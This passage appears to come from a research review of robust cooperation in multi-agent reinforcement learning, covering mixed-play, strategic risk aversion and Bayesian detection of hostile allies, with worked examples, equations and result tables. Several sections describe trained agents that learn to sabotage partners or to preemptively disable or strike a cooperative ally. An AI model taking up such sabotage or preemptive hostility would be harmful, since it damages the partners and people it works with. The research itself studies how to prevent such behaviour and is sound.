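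A handshake uses up a few steps in self-play, but the sabotage doesn't lower the self-play score, because two copies of the same policy always complete the handshake and never reach the situations that follow a failed one. Self-play training therefore doesn't reward good behavior in those situations, and the cross-play term rewards bad behavior.

CoMeDi's safeguard is mixed-play. For a random number of steps, the players take some actions from self-play and some from cross-play, so they often end up in positions that look like games with a stranger. The rest of the game is pure self-play, and the agent trains to maximize its reward over that part, weighted by β. A failed handshake therefore no longer proves that the partner is a stranger, and an agent that sabotages the game after one will sometimes reduce the reward it is trained to maximize.

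Sarkar and colleagues measured the effect in Balance Beam, where two players stand on a line of five positions. Both must move at every step, and they score well by landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty, so a player that steps off in cross-play is almost certainly sabotaging. The researchers trained one pair of players normally and a second pair to be incompatible with the first.

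| Weight on mixed-play (β) | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play games with a step off the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% |

Without mixed-play, the second pair also scored below the perfect 2 in self-play, because it used some of its moves for the handshake instead of the task. A weight of 0.5 removed both problems. With a weight of 1, the second pair copied the first in 24% of cross-play games, so it added less variety.

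Mixed-play also helped agents that later worked with people. Sarkar and colleagues used each set of policies to train a cook, and 25 people played with these cooks in an Overcooked layout where players easily get in each other's way. Participants averaged 3.68 with the cook trained with CoMeDi's policies, 2.48 with the cook trained with policies that had learned without mixed-play, and 3.25 with an expert human.

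### Does mixed-play work?

Lauffer and colleagues argue that mixed-play addresses only one way sabotage can arise. It makes an agent unsure who its partner is, but an agent may be able to sabotage without knowing. They illustrate this with another one-move game, in which one player chooses A or B and the other chooses C, D or E.

| Payoff to both | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
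| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The natural pair of incompatible teams is A with C and B with E. Each team scores 1 with itself, and mixed teams score 0. If the first team replaces C with D, it loses only 0.1 in self-play, but its second player now lowers the score with a partner that chooses B from 0 to −1. With the weight that Lauffer and colleagues used, λ = 0.25, the swap gains 0.25 and loses 0.1. The rationality constraint excludes D because it is worse than C whatever the partner chooses. Hiding the partner's identity through mixed-play doesn't help here, because the second player can choose D without knowing who its partner is. In a game this short, mixed-play only puts more weight on self-play, so it prevents the swap only if that weight is large enough.

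Lauffer and colleagues also changed STORM so that both agents lost 0.1 points for every step either spent in the top-left square. In cross-play, CoMeDi's agents learned to go there and incurred a large penalty, while the agents trained with manipulators avoided the square.

Other evidence is more favorable to mixed-play. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, trained populations of eight agents to meet at any of four points in an open space. Leaving the space ended the game, which gave agents an easy way to sabotage. With LIPO, a method that minimizes cross-play scores without any safeguard, agents left the space in 59% of cross-play games, compared with 9% for CoMeDi. Most of CoMeDi's sabotage came from the last agent in the population, which left in 57% of its games. There were only four meeting points, so by then it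 may have been hard to find a new way to be incompatible without sabotage. A similar lack of options may explain CoMeDi's failure in the cramped room.

Loo and colleagues reduced the figure to 1.1% by simulating self-play from every position that agents had reached in cross-play, whereas mixed-play uses one switching point per game. But they counted sabotage only in this simple task. In the cramped room, cooks trained with a related method of theirs, which learns the simulator, delivered 10.23 dishes in self-play and 0.43 in cross-play. Loo and colleagues present that gap as diversity, but the plate-blocking result suggests it could also come from sabotage, which watching the games would help to check.

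### Sabotage that a rational partner can still commit

The rationality constraint still allows some sabotage. Wang and colleagues point out that a teammate can be a best response to some partner from the start of the game and still sabotage in positions that partner never reaches. For example, a teammate that uses picking up the plate as a handshake satisfies the constraint because it plays perfectly with a partner that picks up the plate, even if it sabotages partners that don't. Lauffer and colleagues' agents avoided this in practice, possibly because the random variation in their play and the training with real partners exposed them to more positions.

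Wang and colleagues' own method, ROTATE, trains each new teammate to maximize the agent's regret from positions reached during play, both with the agent and with the teammate's ideal partner. The teammate also gets a bonus for the return that the ideal partner could still earn from those positions. Sabotage lowers that return and so reduces the bonus. Wang and colleagues prove that a teammate that fully optimizes this objective has a minimum level of competence, which rises with the weight on the bonus. If the best and worst possible returns are 100 and 0 and the two weights add up to 6, the ideal partner can still earn at least 75 on average across these positions, though sabotage remains possible in rare ones. In the five-round game with the S move, ROTATE's teammates almost never chose S.

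Agents trained with ROTATE had the highest average return with unfamiliar teammates on five of six tasks. CoMeDi came second overall, which suggests that its policies are useful practice partners despite their remaining sabotage.

Another method in the comparison is close to pure worst-case training. It keeps producing teammates that minimize the agent's return, with no requirement that they be competent. Wang and colleagues then tested its agents with competent teammates they had never seen, which few studies of worst-case training do. On the Overcooked layout Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has everything it needs in its own half of the kitchen and can do well alone, these agents did better than all the others, including ROTATE's. On Forced Coordination and in a foraging game, where an agent earns little without its partner, they did worst of all. This fits the one-move game. An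 agent facing an unrestricted saboteur learns to work alone if it can, and otherwise learns very little. Wang and colleagues measured returns, so the comparison doesn't show whether these agents ever harmed their teammates.

### Choosing partners that cannot sabotage

Another approach prevents the adversary from sabotaging games by restricting which partners it can create. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, first trained a generative model on 100,000 games between cooperative agents to turn a list of numbers into a partner policy. They then froze the model and let the adversary choose only the numbers. The adversary can search for partners that the agent handles badly, but it can't train them to behave in new ways. This protection depends on the original games, since a model trained on agents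 that use handshakes could reproduce those handshakes.

Even with this limit, pure worst-case training did poorly. An adversary that minimized the agent's return kept choosing from one small group of useless partners, such as a cook that stood still in a corner. An adversary that maximized regret chose different kinds of partner as the agent improved, and produced a better agent. In Chaudhary and colleagues' study with 40 people, the regret-trained agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method on the harder of two kitchen layouts, with no significant difference on the easier one.

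Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, train an agent without an adversary. Each practice partner is a copy of the agent that takes some of its actions at random, sometimes with a bias toward particular actions. The algorithm tries many such partners and keeps those with whom the agent's scores vary most from game to game. A partner with whom the agent always fails produces no variation, so the algorithm drops it. The partners may play badly, but the procedure doesn't reward them for doing harm.

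Across five Overcooked layouts, agents trained this way averaged 94.4 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 76.8 for the best existing method in the test. Most of that improvement didn't depend on choosing difficult partners. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues used the random partners without selecting for difficulty, the average was still 90.0.

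## Strategic risk aversion: an adversary kept close to the real partner

Qu and colleagues allow sabotage but penalize the adversary for departing from the real partner's behavior. In the salvage-robot game, this penalty could lead to a first strike. In their experiments, however, it made agents do more of the shared work. These results are the strongest evidence so far that guarding against a partner can increase cooperation with it.

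### The objective and its limits

Qu and colleagues call the approach strategic risk aversion, meaning caution about other agents' choices rather than about chance events in the environment. An agent's full score is

$$\min_{p}\Big[J(\pi,p)+\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\sigma)\Big]+\eta\,H(\pi).$$

The first part is the salvage robot's score, in which a larger τ lowers the penalty on the imagined partner *p* for differing from the real partner σ. The last term is new and rewards the agent for some randomness. *H* is the entropy of the agent's policy, which is highest when the agent chooses all actions equally often, and η is the weight on that entropy.

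The agents are at a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium when none of them can raise its score by changing only its own policy. In economics, "quantal response" means that players choose better actions more often, but not always. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, proposed combining risk aversion with this noisy choice because Nash equilibria can be intractable to compute.

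If τ and η both approach zero, the equilibrium becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If η approaches zero and τ grows without limit, each agent plays its security strategy, the policy with the best worst-case return. If η is above zero and the game has finitely many actions, agents give every action some probability, so a large enough τ lets the adversary choose whatever hurts the agent most.

### One adversary for each agent

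The training algorithm, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), gives each agent its own adversary network. In each round, the agent plays a batch of games with its adversary in the partner's place, then updates its policy with PPO to raise its return in those games. The adversary updates its policy to lower that return, but is penalized for differing from the real partner's current policy. The other agent trains in the same way.

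The real partner therefore affects the agent's training only through the penalty on the adversary for deviating from that partner. As the partner learns, the adversary has to follow it. Qu and colleagues credit this constraint with avoiding the instability of unrestricted adversaries. SRPO takes about as long to train as IPPO, their experimental baseline, which uses PPO to train each agent alongside its real partner without an adversary.

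The SRPO paper doesn't prove that SRPO reaches the equilibrium. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang, 2026) proves that a related algorithm converges.

### Two robots and a target

Qu and colleagues' first example has two robots moving an object to a target at distance *ā*. Robot *i* exerts a force $a_i$ and gets

$$-\tfrac12(a_1+a_2-\bar a)^2-\tfrac12 a_i^2.$$

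Both robots share the first term, the penalty for missing the target. The second is the robot's private cost of effort. At equilibrium, each robot's average force is

$$m=\frac{\bar a}{3-\tau\eta/2},\qquad \tau\eta<2.$$

(The main text of the paper prints the denominator as 3 − τη, but the derivation in its appendix leads to the formula above.) With *ā* = 1, and leaving out a constant loss from the robots' randomness, the results are:

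| τη | Average force of each robot | Average force it imagines from its partner | Return to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.111 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | −0.100 |
| 1.71 | 0.467 | 0.067 | −0.111 |
| Just under 2 | 0.500 | 0.000 | −0.125 |

Without risk aversion, each robot pushes too little because it is penalized for all of its own effort but ignores the benefit to its partner. Risk aversion makes each robot plan for a partner that pushes less than the real one, so it pushes harder to make up the difference. At τη = 1, the two distortions cancel, and each robot exerts the force that is best for the pair. With more risk aversion, they push too hard, and when τη exceeds about 1.71, they earn less than they would with no risk aversion. When τη is 2 or more, the adversary can lower the score without limit.

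The first theorem generalizes part of this example. It covers games in which the shared reward is a concave quadratic function of the sum of everyone's actions and each player has a private quadratic cost for its own action. It applies when there is exactly one equilibrium in which players draw their actions from normal distributions. Within the range of τ that keeps scores finite, the expected shared reward at this equilibrium always rises with τ. The theorem doesn't cover returns after private costs are subtracted, and those returns can fall, as they do in the table.

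### When one contribution is enough

Free-riding means leaving the costly work to a partner. Qu and colleagues measure it by δ, the difference between the two players' expected private costs. Their second theorem applies to symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions. If

$$\tau>\frac{C}{\delta^2},$$

no equilibrium has a cost difference greater than δ. *C* depends on the game's rewards and costs and on η. Halving the difference that the theorem allows therefore requires four times as large a τ.

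In their example, both players get 1 if at least one of them contributes, and each player who contributes loses 0.4. With η = 0.2 and no risk aversion, the game has three equilibria. In one, each player contributes about 56% of the time. In the other two, one player contributes about 88% of the time and the other about 20%.

Free-riding is efficient here because a second contribution adds nothing. The unequal pairs average 0.69 per player, compared with 0.58 for the equal pair. But if two free-riders from different pairs meet in cross-play, each has an expected payoff of only 0.27, because usually neither contributes.

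As τ rises, the unequal equilibria move closer together, and at about τ = 0.83 they merge into the equal one. Above that value, both players contribute at the same rate, which starts at 60%, reaches 79% at τ = 10 and approaches 95% in the limit. Each player's return peaks at about 0.64 near τ = 10, then falls to 0.62 as they duplicate more of each other's work. These agents lose less with an unfamiliar partner, but they make less use of a reliable one. With a partner that always contributes, an agent that contributes 95% of the time gets 0.62, while an idle agent would get 1.

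In the theorem's proof, the efforts become equal because both players' objectives approach the same worst-case objective as τ grows, and this objective doesn't depend on the partner's actual policy. The entropy term gives it a single best policy, so both players end up close to that policy. But the theorem doesn't guarantee high effort, since two players that both contribute almost nothing also satisfy it.

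### Kitchen, Tag and Hanabi

Qu and colleagues then tested SRPO in a kitchen on a five-by-five grid, loosely based on Overcooked. Both cooks get 1 point when either picks up an onion and 10 when either delivers one to the pot. Each cook individually loses 0.2 points for each move it makes and 2 for a collision, so it can gain by standing still while its partner works.

Qu and colleagues trained 30 pairs with each method and tested the agents in every combination. IPPO always produced a pair in which one cook avoided moving and the other did the work. Two idle cooks paired in cross-play did badly. With SRPO, both cooks worked. They scored higher than IPPO's cooks with their training partners, and their scores held up with partners they hadn't trained with. When the researchers varied τ, small values still produced free-riding and large ones removed it.

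In Tag, two chasers share a point whenever one of them catches a runner. Qu and colleagues first trained the runner, then froze it and trained the chasers. When paired with their training partners against the runner they had trained against, SRPO's chasers scored slightly lower than IPPO's. The researchers' first theorem requires the reward to depend on a simple sum of efforts, and they attribute the lower scores to Tag not meeting this condition. With an unfamiliar partner or runner, IPPO's scores dropped sharply while SRPO's barely changed.

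Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Teams can give hints meanings that strangers don't understand. Qu and colleagues used a small version with three colors and three ranks, and trained ten teams with each method. SRPO's scores dropped less than IPPO's when players from different teams played together, in both two-player and four-player games.

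The value of τ was 10 in the kitchen and 0.01 in Hanabi. If the partner chooses an action 1% of the time, an adversary that always chooses it receives a penalty of log(100)/τ, or about 4.6/τ. That is 0.46 in the kitchen, far less than the 10 points for an onion, and about 460 in Hanabi, where a perfect game scores 9. The comparison is rough because PPO programs often rescale rewards, but the Hanabi adversary could probably do little more than copy the real partner. The benefit of training with it may have come from a little extra variety rather than from preparing the agent for a harmful partner.

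Variety from random actions alone didn't give reliable cross-play in the other two tasks, the kitchen and Tag. Qu and colleagues trained IPPO with different entropy weights, and none was enough. But they didn't compare SRPO with methods that train agents with a varied pool of partners, so a pool without any adversary might have worked as well.

### Language models that check each other's answers

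In the last experiment, pairs of language models solved grade-school math problems from a collection called GSM8K. Each model first answered alone. In two further rounds, it saw both models' previous answers and could revise its own. Qu and colleagues trained four small Qwen models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and then paired models of different sizes trained with the same method. Joint accuracy is the share of problems that both models got right in the final round.

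| Pair (billions of parameters) | SRPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.622 | 0.605 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 0.686 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 and 4 | 0.873 | 0.846 |
| 0.6 and 3 | 0.616 | 0.573 |
| 0.6 and 4 | 0.848 | 0.711 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.732 | 0.709 |

SRPO did better in all six pairings, but three of the gaps are below 0.03, and the table has no error ranges. The largest gap, 0.848 against 0.711, is much harder to attribute to chance.

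Qu and colleagues also paired each trained model with a Llama model not trained for the task, and scored only the trained model's answers. The 3-billion-parameter model got 0.632 when trained with SRPO and 0.552 with IPPO, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model got 0.671 and 0.587. SRPO's gains over IPPO were smaller for the other two models, at 0.027 and 0.016.

The smallest SRPO model scored only 0.405 with the Llama model, but it must have answered at least 87.3% of problems correctly when paired with the largest Qwen model, so it almost certainly adopted many of that partner's answers rather than ignoring them. The smallest IPPO model did much the same, so SRPO seems to have improved resistance to bad answers without removing the ability to benefit from good ones.

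SRPO had a small drawback here too. During training, its agents debated adversaries that tried to mislead them, and accuracy after the debate was slightly lower than with the other method. Accuracy before the debate was about the same for both, which suggests that SRPO changed how the models used each other's answers rather than how well they reasoned alone.

### Games where caution reduces cooperation

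In the examples that favor risk aversion, an agent's effort matters more when its partner does less. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes. In the M3DDPG crate example, the efforts were strategic complements, meaning that each player's effort mattered more when the other contributed more. The robot in that example pushed less as its perturbation budget grew.

The contribution game's result reverses if both players must contribute to earn the reward of 1 and everything else stays the same. Without risk aversion, both contribute about 94% of the time and get 0.50 each. As τ grows without limit, the contribution rate falls to 12% and each player's return falls to −0.03. Neither player free-rides on the other, because both rarely contribute.

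Eichberger and Kelsey, in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, had already found that uncertainty about other players has opposite effects in the two kinds of game, and that it may reduce free-riding when people donate to a public good. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, used a different distance to measure departures from expected behavior. They found that guarding against such departures often raised equilibrium payoffs in games that included congestion and competition between firms. Two studies from 2026 show that it does not always do so.

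Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trained agents for the same kind of equilibrium in a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid. Two agents that both choose stag get 4 each. Choosing hare always pays 2, and choosing stag alone pays nothing. The least cautious agents learned to hunt stag and reached team returns near 60, while the most cautious settled for hare and returns near 20. (In these experiments, low values of τ mark the most cautious agents, the reverse of Qu and colleagues' usage.)

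Gonzales and colleagues made the partner repeat a fixed action part of the time and measured the share of return that each agent kept. The cautious hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs. However, a stag-hunting team could lose two thirds of its return and still earn as much as the hare hunters.

In the Overcooked experiment, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their return with a partner that took a fixed action 30% of the time, while less cautious agents and agents trained for a Nash equilibrium kept under 40%. Moderate caution had little effect on scores with training partners.

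In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue more generally against caution in stag hunts. In one of their games, hunting stag gives a reward of 5 if the partner also hunts stag and −5 if it doesn't, while hunting hare always gives 2. An ordinary agent hunts stag if its partner does so at least 70% of the time. A risk-averse agent subtracts a multiple of the reward's standard deviation from the value of hunting stag, but the value of hunting hare stays the same because it doesn't depend on the partner. If the agent subtracts half a standard deviation, it needs a partner that hunts stag at least about 87% of the time.

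Ganguly and colleagues instead propose an algorithm that learns cautiously. It takes smaller steps when learning from stag hunts with an unpredictable partner, so that a few accidental failures don't end cooperation. Their experiments are hard to interpret because the paper describes the same setting as risk-averse in its theory and risk-seeking in its results. The argument about the threshold doesn't depend on those experiments.

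### If the robot could switch its partner off

The agents in Qu and colleagues' examples respond to a partner that might do its worst by working harder, because they have no other protection. In the game where one contribution is enough, working harder protects them fully. The worst a partner can do there is nothing, which is also what a disabled partner does, so disabling it would not make an agent safer.

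The two robots are in a different position, because a partner can push the object too far or drag it backwards. Suppose one robot could switch the other off without penalty before they start. Working alone, it would do best with a force of 0.5 and would get −0.25. The scores below use η = 0.3 and include the loss from the partner's randomness but not from the robot's own, which is the same whether it works alone or with the partner. At τη = 1, the setting where risk aversion helps most, the robot's risk-adjusted score for working together is −0.22, so it leaves its partner on. By τη = 1.4, that score has fallen just below −0.25, so the robot switches its partner off, even though working together would actually have given it about −0.18.

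At τη = 1.4, the adversary lowers the imagined partner's average force from 0.43 to 0.13 and more than triples the variance. The robot can make up for a low average by pushing harder, but it can't protect itself against a force that might be far too large or point the wrong way. Switching the partner off removes both problems. This fits the definition of preemptive hostility, although the partner in this example would benefit, since it would share the result without any effort. The robot's score doesn't include the partner's losses, so the robot would make the same choice if being switched off harmed the partner.

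None of Qu and colleagues' tasks offers such a choice. Their cooks can collide or block each other, but neither can remove the other from the kitchen. The chasers can't remove each other from the game, Hanabi players can't exclude a teammate, and a language model can ignore its partner's answers but can't stop it from answering. A cautious agent in these tasks had little to gain from harming its partner. The researchers measured returns, accuracy and how evenly agents shared the work.

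## Agents that keep a belief about whether an ally is hostile

Qu and colleagues' agents are equally cautious in every game, however well their partner behaves. An agent could instead watch its allies, cooperate with those that act normally and guard only against those that don't. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues developed this idea for teams that share a reward. (In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that may fail in any way, including the most damaging one.) Teams trained this way often lose little reward when every member is cooperative, but an agent can be wrong about whether an ally is hostile.

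### Types and beliefs

Each agent is randomly assigned a type, cooperative or adversarial, at the start of each game. An adversarial agent follows a separate policy that minimizes the team's reward. Types stay fixed during the game, and the cooperative agents can't see them. In the experiments, at most one agent per game is adversarial.

In this framework, M3DDPG and ROMAX, which perturb the actions of all the other agents, consider only the possibility that every other agent is adversarial. An agent that is already certain of its allies' types can't learn anything more about those types by watching them. RADAR (2021) trains teams in which only some members are hostile, but Li, Guo and colleagues class it with the methods that act on a fixed probability that an ally is hostile.

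Write θ for one possible assignment of types, p(θ) for its probability before the game, and *H* for everything an agent has observed so far. $V_\theta$ is the team's expected return when the types are θ, the cooperative agents follow π and the adversary follows $\hat\pi$. The two kinds of robustness are

$$\text{ex ante:}\;\; \max_{\pi}\sum_{\theta}p(\theta)\,\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(\pi,\hat\pi)\qquad\quad \text{ex interim:}\;\; \max_{\pi}\sum_{\theta}p(\theta\mid H)\,\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(\pi,\hat\pi).$$

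Both objectives assume that an adversary will cause as much harm as it can. During the game, an ex ante agent keeps the same odds that an ally is hostile, while an ex interim agent updates them by Bayes' rule after each observation.

Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, in the limit of an endless game, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante one against a worst-case adversary, whatever the true types are. The proof requires a finite number of type assignments, each with a prior probability above zero, and agents that act optimally on correctly updated beliefs. The guarantee applies once the belief has settled on the truth, so it does not cover the period when an agent is still unsure and might attack an innocent ally. The belief settles on the truth only if different types behave differently, so an adversary that acts exactly like a good teammate until the last step would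 escape notice.

### How one odd move can lead to a first strike

Suppose the two salvage robots work side by side for a step before choosing whether to hold or strike. The first robot thinks there is a 10% chance that its partner is hostile and will strike. It has learned that hostile partners swing their cutter arm toward it in 60% of steps, and cooperative ones in only 5%. The partner swings its arm. By Bayes' rule,

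$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{swing})=\frac{0.1\times0.6}{0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.05}\approx0.57.$$

That is above the 5/14 threshold for striking, so the robot attacks after one odd move. An ex ante robot would still use 10% and would not attack.

Updating its belief raises the robot's average return from 2.6 to about 2.9, because it now avoids most attacks. But it also strikes a cooperative partner in 4.5% of all games, and 43% of its strikes hit cooperative partners. The ex ante robot, which relies on its 10% prior, never struck a cooperative partner. Updating is still a large improvement over assuming everyone is hostile and always striking, but the average return doesn't show the preemptive hostility it introduces.

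A clumsy partner is more likely to be mistaken for a hostile one. Suppose a cooperative partner has a loose joint that makes its arm swing in 30% of steps, and the robot's model of cooperative partners doesn't include loose joints. Each swing multiplies the robot's odds that the partner is hostile by 12, and each step without a swing multiplies them by about 0.42. The swings outweigh the other steps when they occur in more than about 26% of steps, so the longer the robot watches this partner, the more certain it becomes that the partner is hostile.

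The designer can reduce such errors by adding a clumsy partner type. If the robot starts with probabilities of 10% for hostile, 30% for clumsy and 60% for ordinary partners, a single swing raises the chance of hostility to 33%, and the robot holds. If it then keeps watching for enough steps, it will learn to tell a clumsy partner's 30% swing rate from a hostile partner's 60%.

### Training a team to recognize an adversary

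Exact Bayesian updating requires the other agents' policies, which a deployed agent doesn't have. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the types from an agent's history. During training, they correct its estimates using labels for which agents are adversarial. The policy receives the estimate as an extra input. They call the algorithm EIR-MAPPO, for "ex interim robust MAPPO", and compare it with EAR-MAPPO, an ex ante version without the belief.

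In half of the training games every agent is cooperative, and in the other half one is an adversary trained to do as much damage as possible. The cooperative examples all come from the team itself. An unfamiliar partner that plays clumsily resembles neither the team nor the adversary, so the network has no reliable basis for classifying it as cooperative or hostile.

One of the test games shows how much reward an agent can lose by wrongly suspecting its ally. Two agents play 100 rounds and must choose matching actions in one state and different actions in the other. With a hostile ally, an agent can do no better than choose at random, which succeeds half the time and protects the agent without disabling anyone. If it did the same with a cooperative ally, it would lose half the reward the pair could have earned.

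The other games were Level-Based Foraging, in which agents must cooperate to collect food, and a StarCraft battle with four marines against three. Li, Guo and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds, froze the resulting teams and trained a new adversary to take over each member in turn. Under attack, EIR-MAPPO scored close to the maximums of 50 in the matching game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft. Without an attack, it scored about as well as ordinary MAPPO.

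The researchers also replaced one ally with an agent that moved at random, which is more like a faulty ally than a hostile one. EIR-MAPPO performed well in this test too. On average across this and the other disturbances tested, it beat the baselines by about 6% in the matching game and in foraging, and by 25% in StarCraft. The researchers report only rewards for these tests, so it isn't clear whether the agents recognized the random ally as harmless or treated it as an enemy.

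### Grading adversaries by the damage they do

In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) argue that two types are too few. Some faulty or compromised agents do less than the worst possible damage, and a team trained only against the worst adversaries may respond badly to them. The paper's method, BATPAL, sorts adversaries by severity.

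They first train an ordinary team, called the reference team, whose expected return is $V_{\max}$. They then let an adversary control one member and find the lowest return it can force on the rest, $V_{\min}$. If the reference team gets *V* when an adversary ρ controls that member, the adversary's severity is

$$\eta(\rho)=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

A severity of 0 means no damage and 1 means the most damage possible. Kazari and Dán divide this range into *K* equal grades, usually four, and train an adversary for each. Each adversary learns to do as much damage as it can to the team in training, while a penalty keeps the damage it would do to the reference team within its grade. The team in training faces all of these adversaries and learns to estimate which agent is compromised and how severely.

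For a policy built to withstand the worst adversary in grade *k*, regret against any adversary in that grade is at most

$$\frac{k\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})}{K}.$$

The limit on regret holds because the reference team loses no more than this amount to an adversary in grade *k*, the best worst-case policy for the grade guarantees at least as much return as the reference team does, and no team can earn more than $V_{\max}$. In 2s3z, a StarCraft battle with five units on each side, $V_{\max}$ is 15.3 and $V_{\min}$ is 4. With four grades, the limit is about 2.8 for the mildest grade and 11.3 for the most severe. With a single grade, it would be 11.3 for every adversary.

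The bound assumes that agents observe the full state of the game. It also applies to a separate policy for each grade and each compromised agent, whereas BATPAL trains one policy that has to infer the grade and the compromised agent from its observations. The bound therefore explains why grading should help with mild faults, but it doesn't guarantee how well a team trained with BATPAL will perform.

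Grading hostility by severity lets an agent classify a slightly clumsy ally as something other than the worst possible enemy. But severity measures damage to one particular team, and a competent stranger with different habits can do a lot of damage. In Lauffer and colleagues' cramped kitchen, the counterclockwise cook lowered a self-play agent's score by 98% without sabotaging anything. If the lowest possible score is zero, that cook's severity is 0.98, which is in the top grade.

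### Scores with and without an attack

Kazari and Dán compared BATPAL with three other robust methods: EIR-MAPPO, Gen-Maxmin and RAP. Gen-Maxmin trains against an adversary that acts as a worst-case adversary half of the time and cooperates otherwise. RAP trains against a population of worst-case adversaries. In the table, the first number in each cell is the clean return. The second is the return when one agent is controlled by an adversary that tries to minimize the team's reward and that none of the methods had trained against. Spread is the cooperative navigation game from the particle world, and MMM is a StarCraft battle with ten units per side. The foraging and Spread scores are converted back from a normalized scale.

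| Method | Foraging (reward) | Spread (reward) | StarCraft 2s3z (wins) | StarCraft MMM (wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no defense | 0.73 / 0.48 | −48 / −114 | 96% / 0% | 100% / 46% |
| EIR-MAPPO | 0.60 / 0.45 | −51 / −119 | 96% / 35% | 98% / 75% |
| Gen-Maxmin | 0.67 / 0.48 | −56 / −95 | 98% / 22% | 100% / 79% |
| RAP | 0.64 / 0.49 | −108 / −189 | 94% / 20% | 100% / 78% |
| BATPAL | 0.74 / 0.52 | −47 / −74 | 98% / 72% | 100% / 89% |

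BATPAL lost no clean return in any of the four tasks and did best under this attack in all of them. EIR-MAPPO lost almost none in StarCraft but 18% in foraging, where it did worse than undefended MAPPO even under attack. Li, Guo and colleagues, however, found no loss in foraging. They used a different version of the game, with four agents instead of five and less food. They also saved only versions of the team that had become more robust without losing cooperative reward, which would hide some of the loss.

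In the same experiment, Kazari and Dán also trained two adversaries to balance damage against the risk of looking abnormal. In 2s3z, undefended MAPPO won no battles against the openly destructive adversary, 10% against a stealthier one and 38% against the stealthiest. An adversary that behaves almost normally is harder to identify, but in this task it also did less harm.

To test how much the belief contributes, Kazari and Dán removed it from BATPAL. In Spread, the clean return fell from −47 to −74, because agents that couldn't tell a safe game from a dangerous one were cautious in both. In 2s3z, the clean win rate barely changed, at 96%, but the win rate under the attack in the table fell from 72% to 33%. Removing the belief probably also removed the agents' memory, which may explain part of this difference. According to the published settings, the belief network can remember earlier steps,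 but the network that chooses actions can't.

Giving the agents the true type and severity grade instead of an estimate didn't reliably help. Against the same attack in 2s3z, these agents won only 34% of the time. They had learned to respond to particular adversaries, so an exact label helped little when a new adversary behaved differently from the training adversary with the same label. Similarly, an agent could correctly estimate how much damage a harmless ally does and still not know how to work with it.

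### Faults that come and go

Both belief-based methods assume that an agent's type stays the same throughout a game. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026) train teams for faults that may be brief. Their method, MARTA, uses a learned "Switcher" that decides at each step whether to make an agent malfunction, and which one. The Switcher receives a fixed penalty for each malfunction, so it causes them when they do the most damage. As the penalty approaches zero, the method becomes training against an always-active adversary, which Mguni and colleagues say makes agents too cautious.

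When the same agent was faulty throughout, MARTA and EIR-MAPPO performed about equally well. When any agent could malfunction at any step, MARTA did better in all four environments, with three seeds per method. An agent that has learned to treat hostility as permanent may keep distrusting an ally after a single malfunction, although the experiment didn't measure beliefs. The published returns all come from games with faults, so they don't show how much either method lowers a healthy team's returns.

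### Reacting less to everyone

Agents can also become more robust by paying less attention to each other. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) introduces a method of this kind, called MIR3, that needs no adversary in training. It subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$r_t-\lambda\,I(h_t;a_t).$$

Here $I(h_t;a_t)$ is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions, which measures how much their actions reveal about what they have observed. It is zero if they act the same way whatever happens. An adversary can mislead a team only through what the other members observe, so agents that depend less on their observations are harder to mislead. The researchers prove that the penalized reward is a lower bound on a combined measure of clean and attacked performance. The proof assumes that every history is equally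 likely when averaged over all possible attacks. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold and that the bound can be loose.

The penalty applies to helpful signals as well as misleading ones. Suppose a partner hands the agent an onion or a dish, each half the time, and the agent earns 1 for doing the matching job and 0 otherwise. With the penalty, the best policy responds correctly with probability

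$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\lambda}}.$$

The agent is right practically always when the penalty λ is 0.0005, but 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 62% at λ = 2. An agent that ignored its partner would be right 50% of the time. A strong enough penalty therefore makes an agent fail to respond to cooperation, even though it has no belief that its partner is hostile.

The researchers tested MIR3 on six StarCraft tasks, adding it to MADDPG and to QMIX, another standard algorithm for teams. They used five seeds and trained a new adversary against each frozen team. Under attack, MIR3 teams kept more reward than all the baselines, including M3DDPG and ROMAX. Without an attack, they scored the same as undefended teams or slightly higher. In the task where they varied λ, small values improved scores both with and without an attack, but above 0.0005 both scores collapsed because the agents could no longer use what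 they observed.

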